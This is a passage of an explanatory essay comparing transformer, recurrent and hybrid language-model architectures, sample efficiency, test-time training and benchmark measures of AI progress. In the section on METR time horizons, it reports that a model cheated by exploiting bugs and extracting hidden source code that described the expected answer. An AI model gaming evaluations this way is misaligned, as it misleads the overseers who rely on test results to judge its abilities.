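
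Training at full size is more informative. With 7 billion parameters, the hybrid reached a loss of 2.14 and Olmo 3 reached 2.17, although Olmo 3 was trained on slightly more text. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web pages with 35% fewer tokens, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU with 49% fewer. Olmo 3 therefore needed about 1.5 and 2 times as many tokens, on either side of the 1.7 in the table.

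This is good evidence that the hybrid keeps its advantage at 7 billion parameters, but it comes from one run of each design. The hybrid also had slightly more parameters, 7.0 billion against 6.8 billion. Its recurrent layers replaced sliding-window layers, so the experiment shows only that recurrence beats sliding-window attention. A transformer with full attention in every layer might have done better.

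### A purely recurrent design

In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested a version of xLSTM that is a linear RNN and uses no attention. They compared it with the transformer design of Meta's Llama 2 in 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion training tokens. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM, and one of them, Hochreiter, co-invented the LSTM.

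The xLSTM had lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget tested, over almost five orders of magnitude, but its exponents were slightly worse. In separate fits for several ratios of tokens to parameters, they ranged from 0.046 to 0.047, against 0.047 to 0.050 for the transformer. E wasn't subtracted before fitting, so these exponents aren't comparable with those for the older LSTM. The differences are tiny, but they don't suggest that the xLSTM's lead would grow.

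The xLSTM's advantage seems to come from needing less compute for a network of a given size. At the 8,192-token inputs in most of these runs, attention uses a noticeable share of the compute, and a recurrent layer uses less, so the same budget can train a larger xLSTM. When Beck and colleagues compared the best models for each budget, transformers and xLSTMs of the same size had nearly the same loss, so the xLSTM didn't get much more out of each parameter. Its lead was larger at 16,384 tokens than at 2,048, as one would expect if the compute used by attention is the reason.

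The Olmo results need a different explanation. The Olmo hybrid reached the same loss with fewer tokens at almost the same size, so it learned more from each token.

### Why would recurrence help with ordinary text?

The theorems about state tracking concern tasks such as following five cups through any number of swaps. Ordinary text contains few such puzzles, so it isn't obvious why solving them should make a model better at predicting web pages.

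Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation based on a theory that Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. Suppose that predicting text consists of a huge number of small tasks, such as matching a verb to its subject or recalling a capital city. The task of rank k comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(a+1), so a few tasks are very common and most are rare. A model learns a task after meeting it T times. After D tokens it has therefore learned every task with a frequency above T/D, and the tasks it hasn't learned yet account for a share of the text proportional to

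(T/D)^(a/(a+1))

The loss falls smoothly, although the model learns each task all at once.

The exponent in this formula depends only on a, which describes the text, so changing the architecture can't change the exponent. The architecture does affect T. If a network can't express the rule behind a task, it can still memorise the common cases one by one, but this takes more examples. With an exponent of 0.22, a task that needs 1,000 times as many examples adds about 4.6 times as much to B (1,000^0.22). If 4% of tasks were this hard for a transformer and none were for a hybrid, the transformer's B would be about 14% higher. The measured difference is 13%. Nobody has measured the 4% or the 1,000, so the match doesn't prove that this is the cause, but the calculation shows that a small minority of tasks could account for the difference.

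One of the researchers' experiments fits the theory badly. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid had failed the hardest tests of following swaps, but its performance on real text was almost the same. At a billion parameters, its average loss on a set of mathematics, code and question-answering texts was 0.669 bits per byte with negative eigenvalues and 0.667 without them. A hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, which can't follow swaps either, scored 0.698, worse than the transformer's 0.682. So the choice of recurrent layer matters, but probably not because of the ability to follow swaps. The researchers suggest that the simpler Gated DeltaNet may have other advantages in expressivity, or that these layers may train more stably.

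### Which words does the hybrid predict better?

In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) looked for the source of the advantage by comparing the loss of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid at each token of the same books, articles, code and web pages.

The hybrid did better on most kinds of token. Its advantage averaged 0.038 on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 on function words, such as "of" and "the". (A difference of 0.04 means the hybrid gave the correct token a probability about 4% higher.) This pattern remained after adjusting for how common and how difficult the words were. Part of the reason may be that function words leave less room for improvement. If only eight words could fill a slot, using context can reduce the loss by at most ln 8, or about 2.1. The limit is higher for a noun, which could be any of thousands of words.

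The advantage nearly vanished where the text repeated a long sequence from earlier, since attention can find the earlier copy and continue it. It was also smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones, because a closing bracket only has to match one that is already visible.

They then wrote artificial texts to test these explanations. In one test, the text gave two people or objects different attributes, continued with up to 1,024 tokens of filler, and then asked which of them had a particular attribute. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at some. In another test, the model had to close a bracket opened much earlier, and the transformer did better than the hybrid at every distance.

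These results make a looser form of the theory more plausible. The hybrid is better at keeping track of who has what and what the text is about, which ordinary documents require all the time. Li and Merrill's explanation of the pattern in natural text is still a hypothesis, because we can't tell from a label such as "noun" what a model had to compute to predict the word.

### Fitting the results together

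The LSTM study found a difference in exponents and the two newer studies didn't, but they tested very different recurrent networks. The widest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 384 numbers in its memory cell. One recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid stores about 553,000, and the model has many such layers. A quarter of its layers also use attention. The newer designs share other features with the transformer, including its depth and the small feedforward network in each layer. An LSTM that grows only by getting wider may run out of memory or depth when these designs don't. No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them explains the difference in exponents.

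The earlier literature is divided too. Gundlach and colleagues cite work from 2017 and 2022 that found that architecture had little effect on exponents, and a 2021 study of speech in which transformers improved faster than LSTMs. The best reading is probably that an architecture can scale badly if it lacks something important, but designs without such a defect tend to have similar exponents. The theory of many small tasks would predict this if the LSTM's curve looks shallow because its loss levels off at a higher value.

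So the present choice between transformers and hybrids matters less than the debate about it suggests. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold per year. At that rate, a 1.7-fold reduction in the compute needed equals four or five months of growth. It could save a company hundreds of millions of dollars on a billion-dollar training run, but it can't determine whether neural networks of this general kind reach transformative AI. To affect that, a new architecture would have to offer a better scaling exponent, a lower floor on the loss, or abilities that the loss doesn't measure.

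### Does lower loss mean more ability?

The loss is an average over all tokens, so two models can have the same loss and different abilities. In Li and Merrill's three training runs at a billion parameters, a transformer and a pure Gated DeltaNet had about the same loss by the later stages. But on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, the recurrent network's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher. It was much worse at repeating earlier text, a skill that matters for quoting a contract or reusing a variable name. The averages matched because its loss was lower on content words that it couldn't copy from earlier text.

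Such weaknesses can become severe on long inputs. Merrill and colleagues ran several published models on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts. Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model with 7 billion parameters, scored 68% with 4,000 tokens of input, 5% with 32,000 and zero with 64,000. At 64,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored 68% and Olmo Hybrid scored 85%. Falcon Mamba was trained on a similar amount of text, but not the same text, so architecture may not explain the whole difference. The hybrid's lead over Olmo 3 is also partly due to a newer method of adapting it to long inputs. In a separate comparison that used the same method for both, the hybrid scored 77% and Olmo 3 scored 71%.

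Lower loss didn't always bring better scores on shorter tasks either. After the main training stage, Olmo Hybrid was ahead in mathematics and multiple-choice questions but behind on code, at 17.1% against 19.6%. A later stage with more selective data erased that deficit. The researchers then trained both models on long written solutions, with these results:

| Test after training on written reasoning | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
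|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 74.9 | 80.5 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 45.8 | 47.0 |
| AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 57.6 | 55.2 |
| Omega (mathematics) | 37.8 | 35.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 65.5 |

The hybrid kept its lead in knowledge but fell slightly behind in extended reasoning. The AIME has 30 questions, so a gap of 2.4 points is less than one question. After a further stage that trained the models to prefer better answers, however, the hybrid scored 10% on the 2024 contest and Olmo 3 scored 24%. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the causes are the training recipe, which was designed for Olmo 3, and the text-generation software. Small rounding errors can build up in a recurrent state from one token to the next, and the hybrid's scores dropped sharply under the wrong settings.

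If they are right, better recipes and software will eliminate the deficit. But an advantage in loss worth about a third of the training tokens didn't carry over to the tests most like research work.

Scaling laws for loss are therefore only partial evidence about transformative AI. Beck and colleagues didn't test their models on any tasks, and the Olmo tests are mostly questions with short, checkable answers. Nobody has trained two architectures at a series of sizes, given both the same reinforcement learning, and measured how quickly the length of the tasks they can complete grows with compute. An architecture could have an ordinary exponent for loss and a much better one for task length, because a model that makes slightly fewer errors per step can complete much longer tasks.

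### Which large models use recurrent layers?

Several developers have adopted hybrids without waiting for such evidence. Besides the Qwen models, Merrill and colleagues describe these, some of which are mixtures of experts, meaning that they use only part of their weights for each token:

| Model | Parameters | Recurrent layers | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H 8B | 8 billion | Mamba-2 in 92% of layers | 15 trillion |
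| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion, 3 billion in use per token | Mamba-2 in 85% | 25 trillion |
| Kimi Linear | 48 billion, 3 billion in use per token | A variant of DeltaNet in 75% | 6 trillion |
| Falcon H1 | 7 billion | Mamba-2 beside attention in every layer | 12 trillion |

All of these models keep some attention, as expected given the limits on recall. In Merrill and colleagues' tests at the larger sizes, models with attention in a quarter of the layers did best. Those with attention in an eighth or half of the layers did slightly worse but still beat the plain transformer.

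Adoption is weak evidence about scaling, because a company might choose a hybrid to save memory on long inputs and serve more customers per chip, even if the hybrid learned no better than a transformer. The table also includes only models with published weights, so it doesn't show which architectures closed models use.

Comparing the finished models also fails to isolate the effect of architecture. On a set of mathematics tests, Falcon H1, a hybrid, scored 66%, Olmo Hybrid scored 55%, and Olmo 3, a transformer from the same developer as Olmo Hybrid, scored just under 55%. The gap between the two hybrids is much larger than the gap between Olmo Hybrid and the transformer. Falcon H1 was trained on twice as much text as Olmo Hybrid, selected differently, and these differences probably matter more here than the type of layer.

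Software also favours the transformer for now. In theory, Olmo Hybrid should generate long texts faster than Olmo 3, and with standard settings it usually did. But the setting that kept its answers accurate slowed it to between half and nine-tenths of Olmo 3's speed. Storing the recurrent state at higher precision gave similar accuracy without that setting, so the slowdown is probably temporary.

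## Does learning from few examples, or after training, need another architecture?

Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of data. A hybrid can reach a given loss with a third to a half less text than a transformer, but a child learns to speak from thousands of times less. People also keep learning throughout their lives, which AI researchers call continual learning, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training.

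Critics argue that AI can't fully automate most jobs unless it can learn from few examples and keep learning after training. A new employee has to learn how a particular firm does things from a few examples and corrections, which no training set contains in advance, and still remember it a month later.

This argument is much weaker where data are plentiful. The newsletter Transformer compares the 50 hours of supervised practice that Florida requires of learner drivers with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's driverless cars have covered. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven about 130,000 times as far. But one trained system can drive every car in the fleet, so Waymo has to gather that experience only once. Its cars also kept adding miles after they were good enough to carry passengers, so the total overstates how much practice they needed. The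 argument is much stronger for a small firm with a peculiar accounting system, which can't supply millions of examples.

### How large is the gap?

Children hear 100,000 to a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by age three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a figure of about 100 million words by age 13, while *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates 100 million to a billion. Olmo 3 was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, or about 4.5 trillion words, which is 4,500 to 45,000 times the estimates for age 13.

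Frank found another difference, in how learning speeds up. He used vocabulary checklists that parents had filled in for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

(age)^κ

If κ is 1, every hour of listening counts the same. His estimates of κ for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, a child who is 10% older has about 2.7 times the odds of saying the word, compared with 1.1 times if κ were 1.

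Frank then trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. Their κ was about 1, and a lack of child-directed speech can't explain this. But children can also see what people are talking about, and their memory and processing speed improve over these years. They may use the words they know to work out new ones. Frank's evidence comes from parents' reports and fitted curves, so it doesn't show which of these matters.

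His models were all transformers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a recurrent network would speed up as children do. The scaling laws suggest it wouldn't, since each doubling of the data helped the Olmo hybrid by a constant proportion, just as it did the transformer.

### Is the comparison fair?

One objection, which Amodei suggests, is that evolution had already done much of the child's learning. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits per letter. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A newborn therefore can't have inherited anything like a trained model's store of facts, but could have inherited a good learning procedure. That would help explain why children learn from fewer examples than models do, but the gap would still exist.

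Counting words also leaves out everything a child sees, and LeCun's comparison between children and chatbots in Dina's report depends on that. If sight is included, people may not be such efficient learners, and models may need a different kind of data more than a better way of learning. But children blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't explain the whole difference between how children and models learn language.

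*Baby Scale* (2026) offers some support for LeCun. Its models, trained on transcripts of what individual children heard, improved acceptably on grammar as they got more data. On meaning and world knowledge, they improved less than models trained on synthetic text. We'd expect this if children learn grammar largely from words but learn that balls roll by watching them. Another possible reason is that synthetic text contains more explanation than people's speech to toddlers. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) warns that even its pooled transcripts, at 4.67 million words, cover only part of what children hear, and that GPT-2 isn't a good model of how a child learns.

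The comparison is also between a child's whole upbringing and a model's training. A trained model can learn a made-up word from one sentence in its input and use it in the next, which looks much more like an adult learning at work. But Frank points out that models typically gain this ability only after training on far more data than a child receives.

### Is the architecture to blame?

All this supports the claim that models have a deficit, at least in language, but it doesn't show that the transformer causes it. There are at least four other possible causes: the training objective, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights), frozen weights, and fixed-size memory.

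The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly the amount of text a child encounters, provides some evidence that both the architecture and the training objective matter. *Once Upon a Time* reports that changes to these produced the most promising improvements in earlier rounds. The models are small, though, and a method that helps with 100 million words may not help with a trillion.

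LeCun's JEPA mainly changes the training objective and can still use transformers; Meta built V-JEPA 2 from vision transformers. If a later transformer-based version learned as quickly as a child, it would vindicate his criticism of language models and also show that transformers can be sample-efficient.

A world model could also reduce the real-world experience an agent needs by letting it try actions in simulation before it risks mistakes in reality. Transformer notes that for now this works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

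The evidence about the optimiser is thin. In *Nested Learning*, a 2025 paper from Google, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues propose an optimiser called M3. It keeps both a fast and a slow running average of past corrections, so older data influence each adjustment for longer. They present it as a proof of concept and warn that its extra computation may be a problem in larger networks.

Frozen weights prevent lasting learning in LSTMs and hybrids as much as in transformers. Developers freeze the weights partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the network learned earlier. The architecture therefore matters here only if some designs forget less than others.

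A memory of fixed size can't explain the deficit in transformers, because theirs grows with the input.

### Learning from the input, and its limits

Suppose a firm marks its invoices with its own codes. If a clerk pastes ten coded invoices into a model's input, the model can often code an eleventh correctly without any change to its weights. Attention compares the new invoice with the earlier ones and retrieves the codes that went with similar items.

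However, the input is limited in length. A person who reads a million tokens every two weeks reads 26 million in a year. Full attention of the kind in the earlier memory table, which uses 16 KiB per token in each layer, would need about 400 GiB per layer to store them all, and would have to compare each new token with all 26 million.

The model loses whatever it learned from the input when the session ends. Behrouz and colleagues compare this with anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones.

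Their experiments also suggest that lessons can interfere with one another while they are still in the input. They gave models material on two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and asked for translations into English. The models learned from the input when given one language at a time, but when they were given both in sequence, their scores fell almost to the level they reached from their original training alone.

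Developers can get around some of these limits by having a model save notes to files, or by using retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Notes outlast the session, cost little to store, and people can correct them. They work well for facts, such as which customer wants paper invoices. But the model has to find the right note at the right time and work out how to apply it each time. Some skills, such as editing a paragraph, are also hard to write down.

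Two Google studies tested retrieval on questions that require combining facts scattered through very long documents. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) reported in *Titans* that Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval did worse than their own model, which had about a seventieth as many parameters. But the smaller model had been fine-tuned for the test, so this is a poor measure of retrieval in general. In *Nested Learning*, retrieval lost accuracy as documents grew but was still fairly accurate beyond 256,000 tokens.

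### Networks that learn while they run

Test-time training instead changes some of the weights while the model reads. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, give the usual rule. The layer contains a small network f with weights W, which learns to produce each token's value v when given its key k:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓ(f(kₜ), vₜ)

Here ℓ is the error, ∇ℓ is the direction in which changing the weights would increase it fastest, and η is the size of the step. This is ordinary training, one token at a time. If f only multiplies the key by W, and ℓ is half the squared error, the rule becomes

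Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ (I − η kₜkₜᵀ) + η vₜkₜᵀ

This is the update rule of DeltaNet, with the step size η determining what happens to the old entry under the same key.

Some recurrent networks already learn in a small way while they run, and many test-time training layers are recurrent networks whose state is itself a small model that learns. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as a recurrent network with one very large recurrent layer. In the paper's 760-million-parameter model, the state of that layer has 88 million numbers, about 160 times as many as the state of one recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid.

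### Titans and Nested Learning

Titans combines attention over a limited window with a memory module that is a small neural network of one or more layers. Its memory M changes by this rule:

Sₜ = ηₜ Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

When the memory predicts a token badly, it receives a large correction, which the researchers call surprise. S carries some of that surprise to the following tokens, so the memory also records what comes just after an unexpected event. αₜ determines how much the memory forgets. The network computes the coefficients αₜ, ηₜ and θₜ from the input.

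*Titans* tested models of 170 to 760 million parameters, trained on 15 or 30 billion tokens. At the largest size, the best versions averaged 52.5% on eight tests of reading and common sense, compared with 51.4% for a Gated DeltaNet hybrid and 48.6% for a transformer. But in *Nested Learning*, which shares three researchers with *Titans*, a transformer of the same size with the same amount of training averaged 50.1% on those tests. Using that baseline would reduce the lead over the transformer by more than a third, from 3.9 percentage points to 2.4.

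In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt Google's Titans model at a small scale without the original code, which Google hadn't released. The memory module consistently helped, but the whole model didn't always beat established ones, mainly because the researchers had to cut its input into short pieces. They then froze everything except the memory and let it learn from new articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further passes slowly made it worse. Perhaps the frozen layers couldn't use what the memory had learned. The experiment was small, but it shows that a network can keep changing its weights without learning anything useful.

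*Nested Learning* extends Titans into a model called Hope. While processing text, Hope also changes the parts that compute keys, values and step sizes. It then passes the result through a chain of small networks that change at different rates. The fast ones adapt to the current text, while the slow ones are meant to keep lasting information. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, Hope averaged 58.0% on the same kind of tests, compared with 53.4% for the transformer. Hope's loss on Wikipedia text was about 0.22 lower than the transformer's, several times the gap between the Olmo hybrid and transformer at similar compute. The two comparisons use different texts and designs, but a lead this large needs independent replication.

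Hope was worse than the transformer at finding exact details. With 16,000 tokens of input, it found one of several hidden items 15% of the time, compared with 61% for the transformer. A version of Hope with ordinary attention instead of the Titans memory also scored 61%.

The experiments closest to continual learning started from existing transformers. Behrouz and colleagues took Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, made their feedforward networks adaptable, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. When text categories arrived a few at a time, the adapted models sorted text into them better than the same Llama models did by learning from their input. On the two-language test, a model with three extra levels of memory scored almost as high as ordinary learning from the input did on one language at a time. These results suggest that transformers can get better at continual learning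 while keeping their attention layers.

### Changing a transformer's own weights

Tandon and colleagues treat long texts as a problem of continual learning rather than architecture. Their transformer's attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes a training step on the text it has just processed, using ordinary next-token prediction. The step changes only one feedforward network in each of the last quarter of the layers. Each of those layers also has a second feedforward network, which stays fixed to protect older knowledge.

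The starting weights also have to suit this kind of learning. During the original training, the model updates its weights on each text as it would in use, and the training algorithm adjusts the starting weights to lower the loss during those updates. In a small test with all attention removed, updating the weights barely helped without this preparation, but with it the network did almost as well as one with full attention. The preparation is a machine version of learning to learn, one of Frank's candidate explanations for children's acceleration.

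The researchers tested models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. With 3 billion parameters and 164 billion training tokens, their method had slightly lower loss than full attention at every text length up to 128,000 tokens, and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, both combined with sliding-window attention, fell behind as the text got longer.

But the model couldn't recall exact details. In one test, it had to find a passkey hidden somewhere in the text:

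| Length of text | Share of text inside the window | Full attention | Window only | Window plus learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 50% | 100% | 50% | 46% |
| 32,000 tokens | 25% | 100% | 26% | 24% |
| 64,000 tokens | 13% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 tokens | 6% | 99% | 7% | 6% |

The model found the passkey about as often as the passkey happened to be inside the window, so the weight changes did practically nothing to help find it. The loss fell, so the changes evidently stored something useful about the text, but they did not store an arbitrary number. People can similarly learn a lot from a lecture without remembering its first word. An AI system could keep the gist of a text in its weights and use notes to record the numbers.

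Newer versions of test-time training require fewer changes to the model. Feng and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, an existing transformer, some additional training, then updated only the last matrix in its feedforward networks as it read. They reported better performance on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Because the model has to predict the next token, the matrix learns to store information about that token rather than reproduce the current one. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) instead uses the model's own internal representation of the next position as the target.

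Others do want to replace the transformer. Zuzanna Stamirowska, who runs the AI company Pathway, told Lorica (2026) in *What Comes After Transformers?* that transformers are "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience". She has a commercial interest in this being true, because Pathway is developing an alternative called BDH, with a 150-million-parameter model.

### Has an alternative learned more from the same data?

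Tandon and colleagues found that learning at test time lowered the loss of a small transformer, with 760 million parameters, by 0.018, even when its attention window covered the whole text. On the curve fitted to the Olmo transformers, the same reduction would take roughly a sixth more training text. The advantage over full attention shrank as they added compute, then levelled off. Gated DeltaNet followed the same trend, so neither method's advantage seemed to grow with scale.

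Their largest comparison used about 3 × 10²¹ operations, a hundredth of what was used to train GPT-3. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid is a larger test. It needed up to half fewer tokens than Olmo 3, which is the best evidence that changing the architecture can improve sample efficiency at scale. But a model that needs half as much text as Olmo 3 still needs thousands of times more than a child hears, and no architecture in these experiments closed most of that gap.

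The evidence on lasting learning is even weaker. Tandon's method resets the weights to their starting values before each new text, so nothing the model learned from one book carries over to the next. A useful test would give several designs the same stream of work for months, with the same compute and notes, and measure how fast they learn new tasks and how much they forget of the old ones.

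## How far have systems built on transformers come, and can the growth continue?

Language models still need far more text than a child does, but their developers have kept improving them quickly. By early 2026 the best models could do about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, and by autumn one had reached the ceiling on a test designed to expose what AI lacks. Anthropic and OpenAI also say their models now speed up work on the next ones, which is the early stage of the third reading of "scale to".

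### Twelve hours, and then off the chart

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of this progress. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates it. Staff first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying people to attempt it. They then run an AI agent on each task six times, fit a curve of success against task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A 12-hour horizon therefore means that the agent is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert 12 hours. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

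The horizon was 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* puts it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The forecaster had expected the horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but it had already reached half that by February.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the 50% point, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) had expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. Once a model passes nearly all the shorter tasks, its measured horizon depends on those few long ones and on rough estimates of how long they take people. METR (2026) calculated that correcting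 for errors in the human times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. So a measured horizon of 12 hours might really be about eight hours, or as little as five.

Cheating is another difficulty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited bugs or broke the rules. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software.

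Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR (2026) found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, partly because the models' vision is poor. For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published on 20 November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some abilities and weaker results on tasks that need judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at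 scoring philosophical arguments.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that come without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. The people who tried each game could solve it. The ARC Prize foundation runs the benchmark to measure what AI still can't learn as efficiently as people do.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results with two harnesses (the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves). With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses a feature called compaction to manage long conversations.

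| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns show scores for the same model, so neither its size nor its architecture can explain the 37-point gap between the best scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort without the adapter.

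The model mattered too. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's score on that harness, 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retained reasoning and compaction tripled Sol's scores. Tripling 7.8% gives only about 23%, so reaching 99.9% apparently took both a better model and a better harness. That supports the second reading, in which developers add memory and other equipment, much more than it supports plain scaling.

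The most surprising result is that Astra, with the adapter and at maximum effort, needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in learning from few examples. In these games, a current system can learn unfamiliar rules from less experience than a typical person needs, though it first had an enormous amount of training that the person didn't. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize warned from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is.

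OpenAI reports that Astra also scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a collection of research-level mathematics problems.

Some systems built on language models can now solve such problems, but that doesn't mean they will learn to design good experiments next. Developers can automatically score millions of attempts at a game or a mathematics problem with a definite answer, but nobody can score a choice of research direction that way. The models' useless test designs suggest that skill at automatically scored tasks doesn't transfer easily to research. The successes also don't show that scale produced them, because the newest models differ from older ones in their data, reinforcement learning and equipment as well as their size.

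### Are the newest models even transformers?

Leading companies no longer publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell how much the newest models differ from plain transformers. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to years of research and large-scale work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, a description that could fit almost any network. Developers that release their weights do disclose their designs, and several of these designs are hybrids with recurrent layers. If a leading company found such layers useful, it would have little reason to tell its competitors.

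Even the ARC-AGI-3 results have this problem. ARC Prize couldn't see the reasoning state that its adapter preserved for Astra. That state may be ordinary written reasoning. If it includes latent reasoning, though, the system has some of the recurrence that Mozer and colleagues recommend.

People who cite Astra as proof that transformers keep scaling are assuming that OpenAI kept the transformer design, which they can't check. It is reasonable to assume that Astra still relies heavily on attention, since every large hybrid with published weights keeps some attention layers. But if OpenAI changed the rest of the network, Astra's score would be evidence for the modified design, and critics who had asked for a new architecture could claim part of the credit.

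### Is AI speeding up its own development?

For the third reading, test scores matter less than what these systems contribute to AI research. Anthropic earlier said it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of that research. But METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, in part because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse.

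According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing in November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. The blogger Zvi quotes their main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR was confident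 that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and thought AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

The figure is less certain than the interval suggests. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a roadmap (*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, ETV Bharat, 2026). That may be a good reason, but others still can't check the claim about AI's share, which is the part that matters here.

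*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread of short posts begun in 2024, offers a rival explanation. It points out that OpenAI's models also doubled their pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. Agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic's models had no such jump until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. METR itself thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the two accounts differ mainly over what has kept the pace up since.

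### How much faster are the researchers?

If METR is right, the effect on individual researchers must be much larger than twofold. Cotra reasons backwards from the doubling. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better methods, which include better architectures. Compute is growing at its old rate, so methods must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computer experiments. If the two matter equally,

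progress in methods ∝ √(labour × experiments)

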